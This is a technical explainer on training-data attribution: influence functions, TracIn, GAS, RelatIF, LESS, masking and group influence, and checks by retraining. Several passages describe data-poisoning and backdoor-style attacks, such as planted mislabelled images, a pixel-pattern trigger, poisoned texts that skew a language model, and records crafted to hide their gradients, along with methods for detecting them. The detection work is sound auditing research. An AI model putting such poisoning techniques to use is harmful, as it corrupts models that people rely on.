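One can apply either scaling at each of TracIn's checkpoints before adding up the results. Otherwise the checkpoints with the largest gradients, often early in training, dominate the sum. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that their renormalised scores far outperformed the original scores at finding planted records. They attribute the original scores' poor results to relying too heavily on training points and training steps with large losses.

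### Choosing a score for the purpose

A normalised score no longer estimates the effect of removing the point. In the table for the five records, (2, 2) has the largest cosine, but deleting it would move the prediction at x = 2 by an estimated 0.28, compared with 0.8 for the false record.

The gap can be far larger for points with tiny gradients. Suppose a logistic regression without an intercept gives one training point's label a probability of 0.95. A second point lies in the same direction but 3.4 times as far from the origin, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.99995. The two points' gradients have the same cosine with any test gradient. But the second point's gradient is about 300 times smaller, so removing that point would have about 1/300 of the effect. In a deep network, the direction of such a small gradient may be mostly noise. If the gradient is exactly zero, the score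 is 0/0 and therefore undefined. An auditor can exclude points whose gradients are smaller than some minimum, but the choice of minimum then affects which points are listed.

An auditor looking for wrong records, or wanting to know what deleting a record would do, should therefore use the plain score. The size of the effect can itself be the evidence. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, the four remaining children stood out because their influence was so large, and dividing by each record's overall effect could have removed much of that contrast.

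Normalised scores are better suited to explaining a single decision. When Barshan and colleagues' network mistook a red truck for a car, RelatIF returned red cars of similar shape, which makes the mistake understandable. RelatIF can also help with uncertain predictions. The network classified one photograph of a plane as a bird, with plane a close second. When Barshan and colleagues listed the most relevant training images for each label, the planes looked more like the photograph than the birds did, so a reviewer who saw both lists could have overruled the model.

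Choosing a score because its results look reasonable is risky. If a mislabelled record changed the decision, a list that leaves it out is misleading. Barshan and colleagues object that showing badly fitted examples may undermine a user's trust, but in this case the user has good reason to trust the model less. An auditor answering a complaint should look at both lists and disclose any incorrect record on the plain one. Barshan and colleagues also expect that someone working with faulty data may want both.

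### Language models and the format of the answer

In language models, the size of a gradient also depends on the length of the text. A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token has its own loss and gradient. If the training loss is the sum of the tokens' losses, a longer text usually has a larger gradient. For example, if the tokens' gradients are equal in size but otherwise unrelated, the gradient of a 400-token text is 20 times as large as a single token's, while that of a 4-token text is only twice as large. If the loss is an average instead, the 400-token text has a gradient a tenth as large as the 4-token text's, because more of the terms cancel. Unusual texts have large gradients in both cases, since the model gives many of their tokens a low probability. A ranking by dot product may therefore return texts of a certain length, or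 unusual ones, whichever prediction is being explained.

LESS (Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses cosines to avoid this. It selects examples for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions or perform a particular task. The user supplies examples of the target task, and LESS computes the cosine between their gradients and each candidate's at several checkpoints, combines the results, and keeps the top 5% of candidates. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) write in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that LESS uses the cosine to stop an answer's length from affecting its rank through the size of its gradient. This may not work completely, since they also cite work that found influence scores within LESS still varied with answer length.

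Removing the effect of a gradient's size leaves its direction, and Kim and colleagues asked what that direction represents. Xia and colleagues had suggested that it reflects the reasoning skills an example requires. This is hard to check on ordinary data because questions that test the same skill usually share an answer format. To separate skill from format, Kim and colleagues took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school arithmetic, science and computer code, and rewrote them in each of seven answer formats. Two formats asked for a judgement such as True or False, four offered a choice of options such as A to D, and one required JSON, a structured text format. For each of the 35 combinations of benchmark and format, they computed the gradients of 64 examples, then compared the combinations by the average cosine similarity between their gradients.

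Individual gradients are noisy, which pulls these averages towards zero. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average cosine between two sets by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each set. After the correction, the cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same kind of answer format, and about 0 between versions of the same questions with different kinds of answer format. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and in checkpoints from early in training onwards.

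Kim and colleagues then examined the examples that LESS had selected from a pool of about 270,000 for three target benchmarks. In the selection for a multiple-choice benchmark, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. Answers with written-out reasoning were 2.4 times as common in the selection for a benchmark that uses them, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a short-answer benchmark. Single-letter answers still made up only about 3% of the multiple-choice selection, because they were only 0.9% of the pool. The share of long free-form answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of that selection.

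LESS can still be useful for selecting data because, as Kim and colleagues note, examples in the right format often improve benchmark scores. Matching on format is a bigger problem for an auditor who asks which training examples taught a model some fact or skill, because the examples returned may only share the test question's layout. A sensible precaution is to rewrite the test question in another answer format and see whether the same training examples come back. The study used gradients without a Hessian and, in most formats, answers of a single word or letter, which leave little room for content. It is still unknown whether Hessian-corrected scores or longer answers would show the same pattern.

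Hessian-corrected cosines already exist for language models. According to *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method called LoGra compresses the gradients, multiplies them by an approximation of H^(−1/2), and scales them to unit length. Its dot products are therefore close to RelatIF's cosine with the limit on losses. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on 100 random subsets of each of four datasets, and compared the test losses with the sums of each method's scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect rank agreement, TracIn's plain dot products averaged 11.3, LESS 16.2 and LoGra 18.5. So normalised scores can rank groups of examples better than unnormalised ones, even though they don't estimate the size of an effect. But the three methods differ in more than normalisation, and all three agree only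 weakly with the results of retraining.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the top training example came from the same task as the test example, out of 66 tasks. LoGra's top example did 85% of the time, compared with 51% for a general-purpose measure of text similarity. This could be because gradients capture the task, or because they capture the answer format, which probably also differs between tasks. Kim and colleagues' design removes this ambiguity.

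### Scoring points by the uncertainty they remove

Tailor and colleagues take a different approach to mislabelled points. They estimate how much a training point reduces the model's uncertainty about the test prediction, rather than how it changes the test loss. Their measure, information loss, is how much withholding the point increases the prediction's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

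A trained network has a single set of parameters, so it doesn't give this uncertainty directly. Tailor and colleagues replace the network with a Bayesian linear regression whose inputs are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters. In this kind of regression, the uncertainty of a prediction depends on the inputs and an assumed noise level but not on the labels, so a wrong label can't raise a point's score.

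Their formula for a single point becomes easier to interpret if we rewrite it in terms of leverage:

information loss = ½ log(1 + c² h / (1 − h)).

Here c is RelatIF's cosine, computed with this regression's curvature matrix in place of F, and h is the point's leverage in the regression. The ratio h/(1 − h) also appears in Cook's distance. With an ordinary fitted line and the test example at x = 2, (1, 1) scores highest at 0.23, followed by (2, 2) at 0.16. The false record (4, 9) scores 0.08, and it would score the same if its label were correct.

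Unlike RelatIF, the formula gives higher scores to points with high leverage, as Tailor and colleagues acknowledge in terms of variance. It therefore keeps points with odd labels from dominating the list, but not points with odd inputs. Because the cosine is squared, the score also doesn't show whether a point was helpful or harmful. An auditor who wants to know whether a training point pushed a decision in the wrong direction would need another score.

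The method has an advantage when an explanation consists of several examples, because choosing them by adding up individual scores can fill the list with near-copies of one image, each with the same high score. Once one copy is in the list, another removes little further uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues therefore build the list one example at a time, each time adding the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. They call this version information gain. They prove that information gain and information loss have the same best group of a given size if the assumed noise is large enough and there is a single best group.

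To test whether the scores find the true cause of a prediction, Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and changed their labels. The network then misclassified almost any test image with the pattern. Fifty training images were responsible for each of these errors. Information loss put all 50 in its top 50, while influence functions with an approximate Hessian found only 6% of them. But ranking images by the similarity of their features in the network's last hidden layer found 98.5%, with much less computation, so this test gives little reason to prefer the new method over a simple one.

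Tailor and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked training images of the test image's own class and retrained the network. On two image datasets, deleting the images chosen by their methods generally changed more predictions than deleting those chosen by influence functions. On a text task with BERT, an older and smaller language model, influence functions did better when the researchers deleted few examples. They did not test current large language models, where the effect of answer format could be just as strong, since their method also compares gradients.

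## Finding influential points that the model fits well

A record can have a low training loss and still cause most of the distortion in the fitted model. Suppose somebody entered the outlier at (10, 0) twice in the dataset with the five good points on the line y = x. The slope falls from −0.053 to −0.127, and each copy of the outlier has a residual of only −0.70.

| Point | Training loss | Leverage | True slope change on deletion | Cook's distance |
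|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.89 | 0.324 | −0.123 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.249 | −0.036 | 0.06 |
| (2, 2) | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| (3, 3) | 1.98 | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| (4, 4) | 6.43 | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| (10, 0), each copy | 0.50 | 0.465 | 0.074 | 0.14 |

The copies rank fifth and sixth out of seven by training loss. The leverage rule no longer flags them, since their leverage of 0.465 is less than twice the average leverage of 0.286. Cook's distance has fallen to 0.14, from 13.2 when the outlier was alone. Deleting one copy raises the slope by 0.074, a smaller change than deleting the accurate record (0, 0) would cause. Deleting both copies raises it by 1.127, to exactly 1.

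The slope changes in the table are exact, so leave-one-out retraining would produce the same misleading list. The list is misleading because of masking, in which several similar outliers together keep the fit where it is, so removing any one of them changes it little.

### How masking works

The argument that gave r = (1 − h)e for a single point also works for c identical copies. Let e be their label minus the value that the other points alone would predict. Put all the copies on that prediction, where they have no effect, and then move their labels by e. Each label moves the fitted value by he, so together they move it by che, and each copy is left with a residual of

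r = (1 − ch) e.

With two copies and a leverage of 0.465, the residual is 7% of the full error of −10. Deleting all the copies changes the coefficients by −c(XᵀX)⁻¹x r / (1 − ch), while deleting one changes them by −(XᵀX)⁻¹x r / (1 − h). The ratio of the two effects is

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch),

which is 15.2 here. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove this formula and note that the ratio has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as h approaches 1/c. A third copy of the outlier would make the masking worse. Deleting one of the three would change the slope by only 0.027.

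The copies don't have to be exact. If the two false records are (10, 0) and (9, 0), deleting either one changes the slope by less than 0.1, which is less than the 0.13 change from deleting (0, 0). Deleting both false records changes the slope by 1.13.

Belsley and colleagues described masking in 1980 and Atkinson did in 1986, according to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024). Hu and colleagues cite Rousseeuw and Leroy's 1987 book and a 1993 paper by Hadi and Simonoff for masking and for a related problem called swamping, in which outliers make accurate points look like outliers. The table shows swamping too, since the two points with the highest loss, (4, 4) and (0, 0), are accurate.

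A classical remedy is to fit the line with a method that is robust to a minority of outliers. Least median of squares chooses the line with the smallest median squared residual, instead of the smallest mean. Five of the seven points lie exactly on y = x, so the method chooses that line, which has a median squared residual of zero. Both copies then have a residual of −10, and an auditor who sorts by residual finds them immediately. The method works only if most of the points are good, and it can be slow to compute.

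### Handwritten zeros among the airplanes

Hammoudeh and Lowd built a similar example from images. They took 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10, added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, and labelled every zero as an airplane. Networks trained on the photographs alone classified handwritten digits almost at random. Networks trained with the zeros included always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 images clearly caused those predictions.

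They trained 30 networks from different random starting points. For each network, they picked a new zero and ranked the training images by their influence on how the network classified it. They measured how high the planted zeros ranked by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of images ranked so far that are planted, recall is the share of all planted images found so far, and the area averages precision over the whole ranking. A random order would give about 0.015, since 150 of the 10,150 images are planted.

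None of the standard scores consistently ranked zeros in the top five, even though Hammoudeh and Lowd call the task unrealistically easy. Influence functions ranked frogs in the top five, although the networks had classified the test image as an airplane. TracIn, which adds up gradient products over training, did much better than influence functions but still performed poorly.

They traced the zeros' low influence scores to the training loss. All the standard scores contain the loss factor, and for most of training the zeros' median loss was far below that of many photographs, often by several orders of magnitude. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the size of that factor, and doing so improved the area under the curve for every score, by up to 25 times. The top five images were then consistently zeros.

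The best of the normalised scores was gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. It replaces the dot product in TracIn's checkpoint formula with a cosine:

GAS(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cosᵢ(z, z′),

where ηᵢ is the step size at checkpoint i and cosᵢ is the cosine between the gradients of z and z′ at that checkpoint. For the test example z′, the gradient uses the label that the final model predicts, so the auditor doesn't need to know the correct one.

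Normalising the test gradient also gives less weight to checkpoints where the model's prediction differs from its final one, because the test gradient tends to have a large norm there. At those checkpoints, the model does not yet consistently use the features behind its final prediction.

GAS also did well against attacks that other researchers had designed. In one, 50 planted texts among about 67,000 made a language model with 125 million parameters misjudge the sentiment of a chosen phrase. GAS identified these texts almost perfectly, as it did planted speech recordings in which a short burst of noise made the model predict the wrong digit. Some ordinary recordings in the speech data had larger gradients than any planted one, so looking for unusually large gradients would not have worked.

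#### A test on ordinary images

Planted zeros are unusual training data, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested normalised scores on unaltered photographs. They first trained a network on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes, then trained it further to separate the remaining two. They chose a test image that such networks misclassify 10% to 20% of the time and ranked the training images by their influence on it. They then removed a share of the top-ranked images and trained 20 new networks on the rest. They judged a ranking to be better if these networks misclassified the test image more often. They repeated this 30 times for each of five pairs of classes.

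Influence functions and TracIn beat random removal, with or without normalisation, while the representer point method did worse than random. The normalised versions matched or beat the originals at every share of training points removed. For influence functions, the advantage of normalising shrank as the share grew, and the normalised version stopped improving once the share reached about 10%. GAS, the normalised version of TracIn, kept its advantage over TracIn throughout.

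This result is more useful to an auditor than the one with the zeros, because nobody planted anything in the data. But it too measures the effect of removing many images together, so it doesn't show that normalised scores are better at estimating the effect of removing one image. There is good reason to think they are worse at this.

### Were the low scores wrong?

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that influence estimators systematically miss influential records with low loss, and they propose normalisation as the correction. But influence functions estimate the effect of removing one record. If one planted zero were removed, the networks would almost certainly still learn from the other 149 to classify new zeros as airplanes. If so, an influence score near zero for each planted image is roughly right.

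For the seven points, the influence estimate for one copy of the outlier is 0.040, the true effect of deleting that copy is 0.074, and the effect of deleting both copies is 1.127. The estimate for the single deletion is too small by a factor of 1.9, but masking accounts for a further factor of 15.2. Even a perfect estimator of single deletions would rank the copies below (0, 0).

Hammoudeh and Lowd recognise that a group of related records can lower its members' losses, and they describe normalisation as a way to deal with such groups. A group effect seems the better reading of their results, because their experiment shows what the 150 zeros do together but doesn't test what happens when one of them is missing.

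Normalisation can help with masking because the normalised score does not depend on how closely the group has pulled the model towards its members. If we compute RelatIF's cosine for the seven points, using the slope instead of a test loss, each copy of the outlier gets 0.83 and (0, 0) gets 0.75, so the copies move to the top. But the size of this cosine depends only on the inputs, so two accurate records at x = 10 with slightly noisy labels would also get 0.83. The ranking also depends on the choice of normalisation. Dividing by the length of the raw gradient puts (0, 0) first and the copies fourth and fifth. A high normalised score is therefore a reason to look at a record and its neighbours, but only removing them together can show whether they matter.

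### Memorised outliers

A single record with no copies can also have both a low loss and a large effect. The outlier at (100, 0) had both in the least-squares fit, because its leverage was 0.999. The same may be true of many records in a large network, which has enough parameters to fit an isolated odd record without changing its other predictions much. The record's loss is then close to zero by the end of training. Such a record is memorised if the network gets its label right only because the record was in the training set.

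A small logistic regression shows what happens to the scores. Suppose one input is 1 for a mislabelled record and 0 for every other record, and the mislabelled record's other inputs are all 0. The input's coefficient then depends only on this record and a tiny penalty, chosen so that the coefficient is 10. The table shows the loss on a test example with the same inputs and wrong label, and what changes if the training set contains the record twice.

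| | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Test loss | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| Coefficient after deleting one copy | 0 | 10.0 |
| Test loss after deleting one copy | 0.69 | 0.00005 |
| Test loss after deleting every copy | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Deleting a memorised record removes everything the model learned from it if the training data contains only one copy. If there are two copies, deleting one changes almost nothing, because each copy masks the other's influence. The training loss is tiny in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

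For the single copy, the influence function badly underestimates the effect of deletion. It predicts that deleting the record lowers the coefficient by 0.91 and raises the test loss by 0.00004, but the true changes are 10 and 0.69. In logistic regression, a record that the model predicts very confidently usually has little leverage. This one has a leverage of 0.91 because only the tiny penalty otherwise resists a change in the coefficient. Dividing the predicted drop by 1 − h, where h is the leverage, gives exactly 10, and recomputing the test loss at the new coefficient gives the correct rise. The leverage correction can therefore correct the estimates for a memorised record, but it can't reveal a masked pair, because it still estimates the effect of removing only one copy.

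#### Scores taken during training

The same example shows that a score can depend heavily on when in training it is computed. If training starts with the coefficient at 0, the dot product of the training record's gradient and the test example's gradient is 0.25 at the start and about 0.000000002 at the end. The cosine between the two gradients is 1 at both times.

Hammoudeh and Lowd give this as the reason TracIn did better than influence functions on the planted zeros. TracIn's sum includes the moments when the zeros had higher loss than the photographs, whereas influence functions use only the final parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that an attacker could design records whose gradients look harmless at the end of training. But to change a prediction, the records' gradients must align with the target's at some point during training, and a score that covers the whole run can detect that.

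If scores taken during training count only the steps that used a given record, they depend on when those steps occurred. In the third pass through the data, the zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two identical zeros could get very different scores if one was in an early batch and the other in a late one. The checkpoint version of TracIn avoids this by scoring every record at the same points in training. It was much more accurate in the experiment, even though its theoretical basis is weaker.

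A memorised record isn't necessarily a mistake. Hammoudeh and Lowd count deep networks' ability to learn a rare case from one or two examples as a strength.

### When no prediction has raised suspicion

GAS needs a test example, but an auditor may not know which predictions the hidden records affect. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest looking for predictions with an unusually large number of very influential training records. Most predictions depend weakly on many records, but a prediction changed by a small planted group should show this pattern.

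Their procedure, called FIT, computes the GAS score of every training record for each prediction that the auditor cares about. It then subtracts the median score for that prediction and divides by a measure of spread. Both the median and this measure of spread stay reliable even if nearly half the scores are anomalous. A group of extreme scores would shift the usual mean and standard deviation, making those scores look less extreme.

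Finally, it ranks the predictions by their κ-th highest adjusted score, where the auditor chooses κ. If κ is 10, a prediction ranks high only if at least ten training records have a large influence on it. This prevents one odd record from triggering an alarm, but makes groups smaller than κ much harder to detect.

Given a suspicious prediction, FIT removes the records with the most extreme scores, retrains the model, and repeats this until the prediction changes. Masking is less of a problem because FIT removes records together. A changed prediction doesn't prove that every removed record was bad, since removing enough good records would change many correct predictions too. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on removals beyond which a person should investigate.

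### Estimating the effect of a group

Sometimes the auditor already has a group in mind, such as all the records from one hospital or one annotator. The simplest estimate of the group's effect is the sum of its members' influence scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this estimate with binary and multiclass logistic regression on five datasets covering hospital readmissions, spam, two kinds of images, and medical text.

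The researchers formed 1,700 groups per dataset, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Some groups were chosen at random, while in others the points shared an input value, formed a cluster, or had high influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group. The estimated and actual effects of removing the groups had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the groups in the same order. The estimates were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

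The high correlations surprised Koh and colleagues, who had expected that the points in a cluster might each have little influence but a large effect together. They found no general reason for the correlations. For copies of one point in a two-class model, they showed that a Newton step multiplies the summed estimate by 1/(1 − ch), the same factor as in least squares. If that factor is large for some groups and close to 1 for others, the summed estimates can rank the groups in badly the wrong order. They constructed artificial data in which this happened, and other data in which the estimate had the wrong sign.

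The seven points are another such case. Summed influence scores predict a slope change of 0.079 for the two copies of the outlier and −0.111 for the accurate pair (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the true changes are 1.127 and −0.255. Rescaled influence functions, which divide each score by 1 − h before adding, predict 0.148 and −0.160, so they also wrongly rank the accurate pair first. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee assumes that different records overlap little, meaning that one record's label barely affects the fitted value at another. Two copies of a remote outlier overlap as much as any two records can, and the guarantee covers no group of these seven points.

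A correlation of 0.9 or more over 1,700 groups is good evidence that summed scores can rank ordinary groups in a penalised logistic regression. It is weaker evidence about the rare group that an auditor most wants to find. Discussing single points, Hu and colleagues write that estimates can correlate highly with the true effects and still be misleading for extreme cases.

The estimates seem useful for groups that the auditor can name in advance. Koh and colleagues applied them to a set of 392,702 sentence pairs that paid workers helped write. The estimated effect of removing one worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. An auditor can also treat exact and near duplicates as one group before computing any scores, which would have exposed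 the outlier at (10, 0).

### Searching for the most influential group

If nobody knows which records belong together, the auditor has to search for the group of k records whose removal changes the result most. Trying every group takes too long. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) estimates that checking all groups of 10 out of 100 records would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group.

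Taking the k records with the highest individual scores is fast, but it fails in two ways, which Hu and colleagues call amplification and cancellation. The copies of the outlier are an example of amplification, because their joint effect is far larger than the sum of their separate effects. In cancellation, two records each have a large effect in the same direction, but removing both changes the result less than removing one of them. Both problems can occur even when the scores for single deletions are exact.

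Greedy search deletes the record with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates all the effects, and repeats. It works on the seven points if the auditor asks which deletions would raise the slope. One copy of the outlier has the largest positive effect, 0.074. After the refit, the other copy is a lone outlier, and deleting it raises the slope by another 1.053. But if the auditor deletes whichever record has the largest effect in either direction, the search removes (0, 0) and then (1, 1). Both records are accurate, and deleting them lowers the slope to −0.38. The search is therefore worth running separately in each direction.

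Huang and colleagues tested whether several methods for least squares could detect that removing under 1% of the data would reverse a coefficient's sign. Their tests included a small clump of points far from the rest and a single point with extreme leverage and a small residual. Only greedy search with exact deletion effects passed every test. But Hu and colleagues prove that greedy search can miss the best group to remove when that group doesn't include the single most influential record, because it never puts a deleted record back.

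Both findings can be true, because finding a group large enough to reverse a sign is easier than finding the best group of a given size. An audit often needs only a group that reverses the sign.

#### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig give a method that finds the best group without trying them all, provided the auditor cares about one coefficient in a least-squares fit. Let x̃ be a record's input after subtracting the part that the other inputs predict, and let r be its residual. If we keep those adjusted values fixed, deleting a group S lowers the coefficient by

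(sum of x̃r over the records in S) / (sum of x̃² over the records that remain).

Removing a group can have a large effect because its members have large values of x̃r, or because the remaining records provide little information about the coefficient. The fraction makes the search hard because a record's contribution depends on which other records have been removed.

The method, which Dinkelbach published in 1967 for fractions of this kind, starts with a guess η for the largest possible drop. A group's drop is larger than η if its numerator minus η times its denominator is positive. That difference is a sum over records, apart from a constant, so the best group for a given η is the k records with the highest values of x̃r + ηx̃². The method computes the actual drop for that group, uses it as the next guess, and stops when the group no longer changes. As η rises, records with remote inputs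 rank higher even if their residuals are small, so the search can find masked points.

In simulated problems small enough to check every group, the method always found the best one, while greedy search sometimes missed it. These tests covered more than 10,000 datasets of each type. The method usually needed about three rounds, and it took less than 0.2 seconds to choose 100,000 records out of a million. In data from a trial of small loans in Mongolia, both were used to look for records whose removal would lower the estimated effect. Greedy search fell behind at one group size and stayed behind at larger sizes. In most of the other datasets, greedy search came close to the largest possible change, though often with different records.

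The method keeps the adjusted values fixed, which limits its accuracy. For the seven points, the adjustment subtracts the mean, and the method doesn't recalculate the mean after a deletion. It correctly picks the two copies of the outlier, but predicts a slope of 0.096 without them instead of 1. An auditor should therefore refit the model once the search has chosen a group. The method also doesn't apply directly to logistic regression or neural networks.

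Greedy search can still be used for those models. Hu and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression and on a small neural network for handwritten digits, using influence estimates in place of exact effects. At every group size they tried, it found groups with a larger average effect than a single ranking did. For the neural network, they averaged over five models at each step because training the same network twice gives different results. They also had to approximate further there to keep retraining manageable.

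## Checking influence scores by retraining

No exact formula gives the effect of deleting a training point on a neural network, so an auditor has to check influence scores by deleting some points and retraining. The auditor can't do this for every point, so the findings depend on which points they delete and what they compare the results with.

### Setting up the test

An auditor can rank the training points by their signed score for the behaviour in question, from most helpful to most harmful, and select perhaps 20 each from the top, the bottom and the middle, where scores are near zero. The auditor deletes each point on its own, then each group of 20 together, and retrains several times after each deletion with different random seeds. A seed fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the training data. The auditor also needs runs on the full data with the same number of seeds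 and training steps, because a network can change just from further training.

The effect of deleting a single point may be too small to measure. Suppose the test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting one point changes it by 0.001. To make the change twice its standard error, the auditor would need 20,000 runs with the point and 20,000 without it. If deleting 100 such points together changes the loss by 0.1, two runs of each kind are enough.

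Deleting random groups of the same size shows how much the model changes just from having less data. But beating random deletion is a weak test of a score, because high-loss points tend both to score high and to affect the model more than random points do. A score could pass this test even if everything in it except the loss factor were noise.

To test whether influence scores add anything to training loss, the auditor can pair each top-scoring point with one that has the same loss but a score near zero, then retrain without each set. If both deletions have the same effect, sorting by loss would have worked as well, with much less computation. In the six-point example, the accurate point (3, 3) and the outlier (10, 0) have the same loss, but the outlier's estimated influence on the slope is about 20 times as large. That estimate is still far too small, but the scores rank the two points correctly.

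### From logistic regression to deep networks

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for one misclassified handwritten digit. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, deleted them one at a time, and retrained a logistic regression model after each deletion. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely.

They then tried a convolutional network, which is designed for images, with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the training images. Its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so they added 0.01 to each diagonal entry, which is called damping. They deleted each of the 100 most influential images and trained for another 30,000 steps from the fitted parameters. The estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. Pearson correlation measures how close the plotted points lie to a straight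 line.

Larger networks gave worse results. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, chose two test images for each network, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They deleted each of the 40 most influential training images and continued training from the fitted parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the estimated and actual changes. All these networks used weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters.

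| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each number comes from one test image and 40 deletions, so small differences between cells mean little. The decline from the smallest network to the largest is harder to attribute to noise. Weight decay raised the correlation in some settings. On the Iris data, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 did better without weight decay, with a correlation of 0.69 for the highest-loss image.

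On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, both kinds of correlation between influence scores and retraining results were below 0.15 for two random test images. The retraining itself was unreliable here. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over all the data, one test image's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one training image. The researchers suggest deleting groups of images instead.

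Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width on accuracy. They think the earlier finding came from too few repetitions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, they also found low correlations in all but the smallest network. Both studies found that the estimates and the retraining results diverge in larger networks, but they draw different conclusions about which is unreliable.

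Epifano and colleagues suspect that the retraining is at fault when it disagrees with the influence scores. When they tracked the test loss after a deletion, it settled smoothly for the Iris network but jumped sharply for a network trained on MNIST, as if the parameters had left the minimum where they started. They conclude that such tests don't show that the scores are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, the tests can't show that the scores are accurate in those networks either.

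### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data, and found that three parts accounted for most of the gap.

Influence scores can differ from retraining results for three reasons. First, a network's loss has many minima, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one than continuing from the fitted parameters, whereas influence functions describe only the region around those parameters. Second, damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the fitted parameters. Third, training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than the deletion.

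The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the inexact calculation with the Hessian, were much smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining.

The proximal Bregman response function gives the parameters that would result from training a network to raise its loss on one training point while keeping its parameters, and its predictions on the training data, close to their current values. "Proximal" refers to the penalty on moving the parameters, and "Bregman" to the measure of how far the predictions change. For squared loss, that measure is the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The network is trained to match its own earlier outputs instead of the recorded labels, so the result does not include gains from further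 training on those labels.

A one-parameter model that predicts the same number for every record shows the difference. Suppose it is trained on five records with an average label of 5, and training stops early at a prediction of 4. One of the records has a label of exactly 5. Deleting that record and training to the end moves the prediction from 4 to 5, but so does training to the end on all five records, so the deletion itself has no effect. The proximal Bregman response, without damping, moves the prediction from 4 to 3.75, because at 4 this record was pulling the prediction up. The influence function estimates a move to 3.8.

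Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of several networks. On MNIST, the influence estimates had these correlations with the measured changes in test loss, with Pearson first and Spearman second:

| Network | Proximal Bregman response | Retrained from fitted parameters | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.22, 0.35 | −0.55, 0.01 |
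| LeNet | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.25 | −0.19, 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.16, −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98, 0.77 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.45, −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.09, −0.06 |

Bae and colleagues argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't require the exact effect of retraining. That seems right for an auditor who only wants a list of records to read. It is less reassuring for an auditor who plans to delete a record and train a new model, because the retraining columns show almost no reliable relationship with the influence scores.

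### What the tests show about outliers

Most of these tests check only a selected group of outliers. Koh and Liang deleted only the points with the largest estimated influence, and so did Basu and colleagues in the experiment in the table. Such points usually have high loss. In the Iris experiment, Epifano and colleagues deleted the 40 training points with the highest loss. Good agreement between the score and the result of retraining for these points shows that the formula works for outliers that the model fits badly, but it doesn't show how many influential points the score has missed.

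In one experiment, Basu and colleagues also looked further down the ranking. For a small network with weight decay, the estimates agreed well with retraining for the 100 top-scoring images, but much less well for 100 images around the 30th percentile. Part of that drop was probably unavoidable, because the scores there were so close together that training noise could easily change their order.

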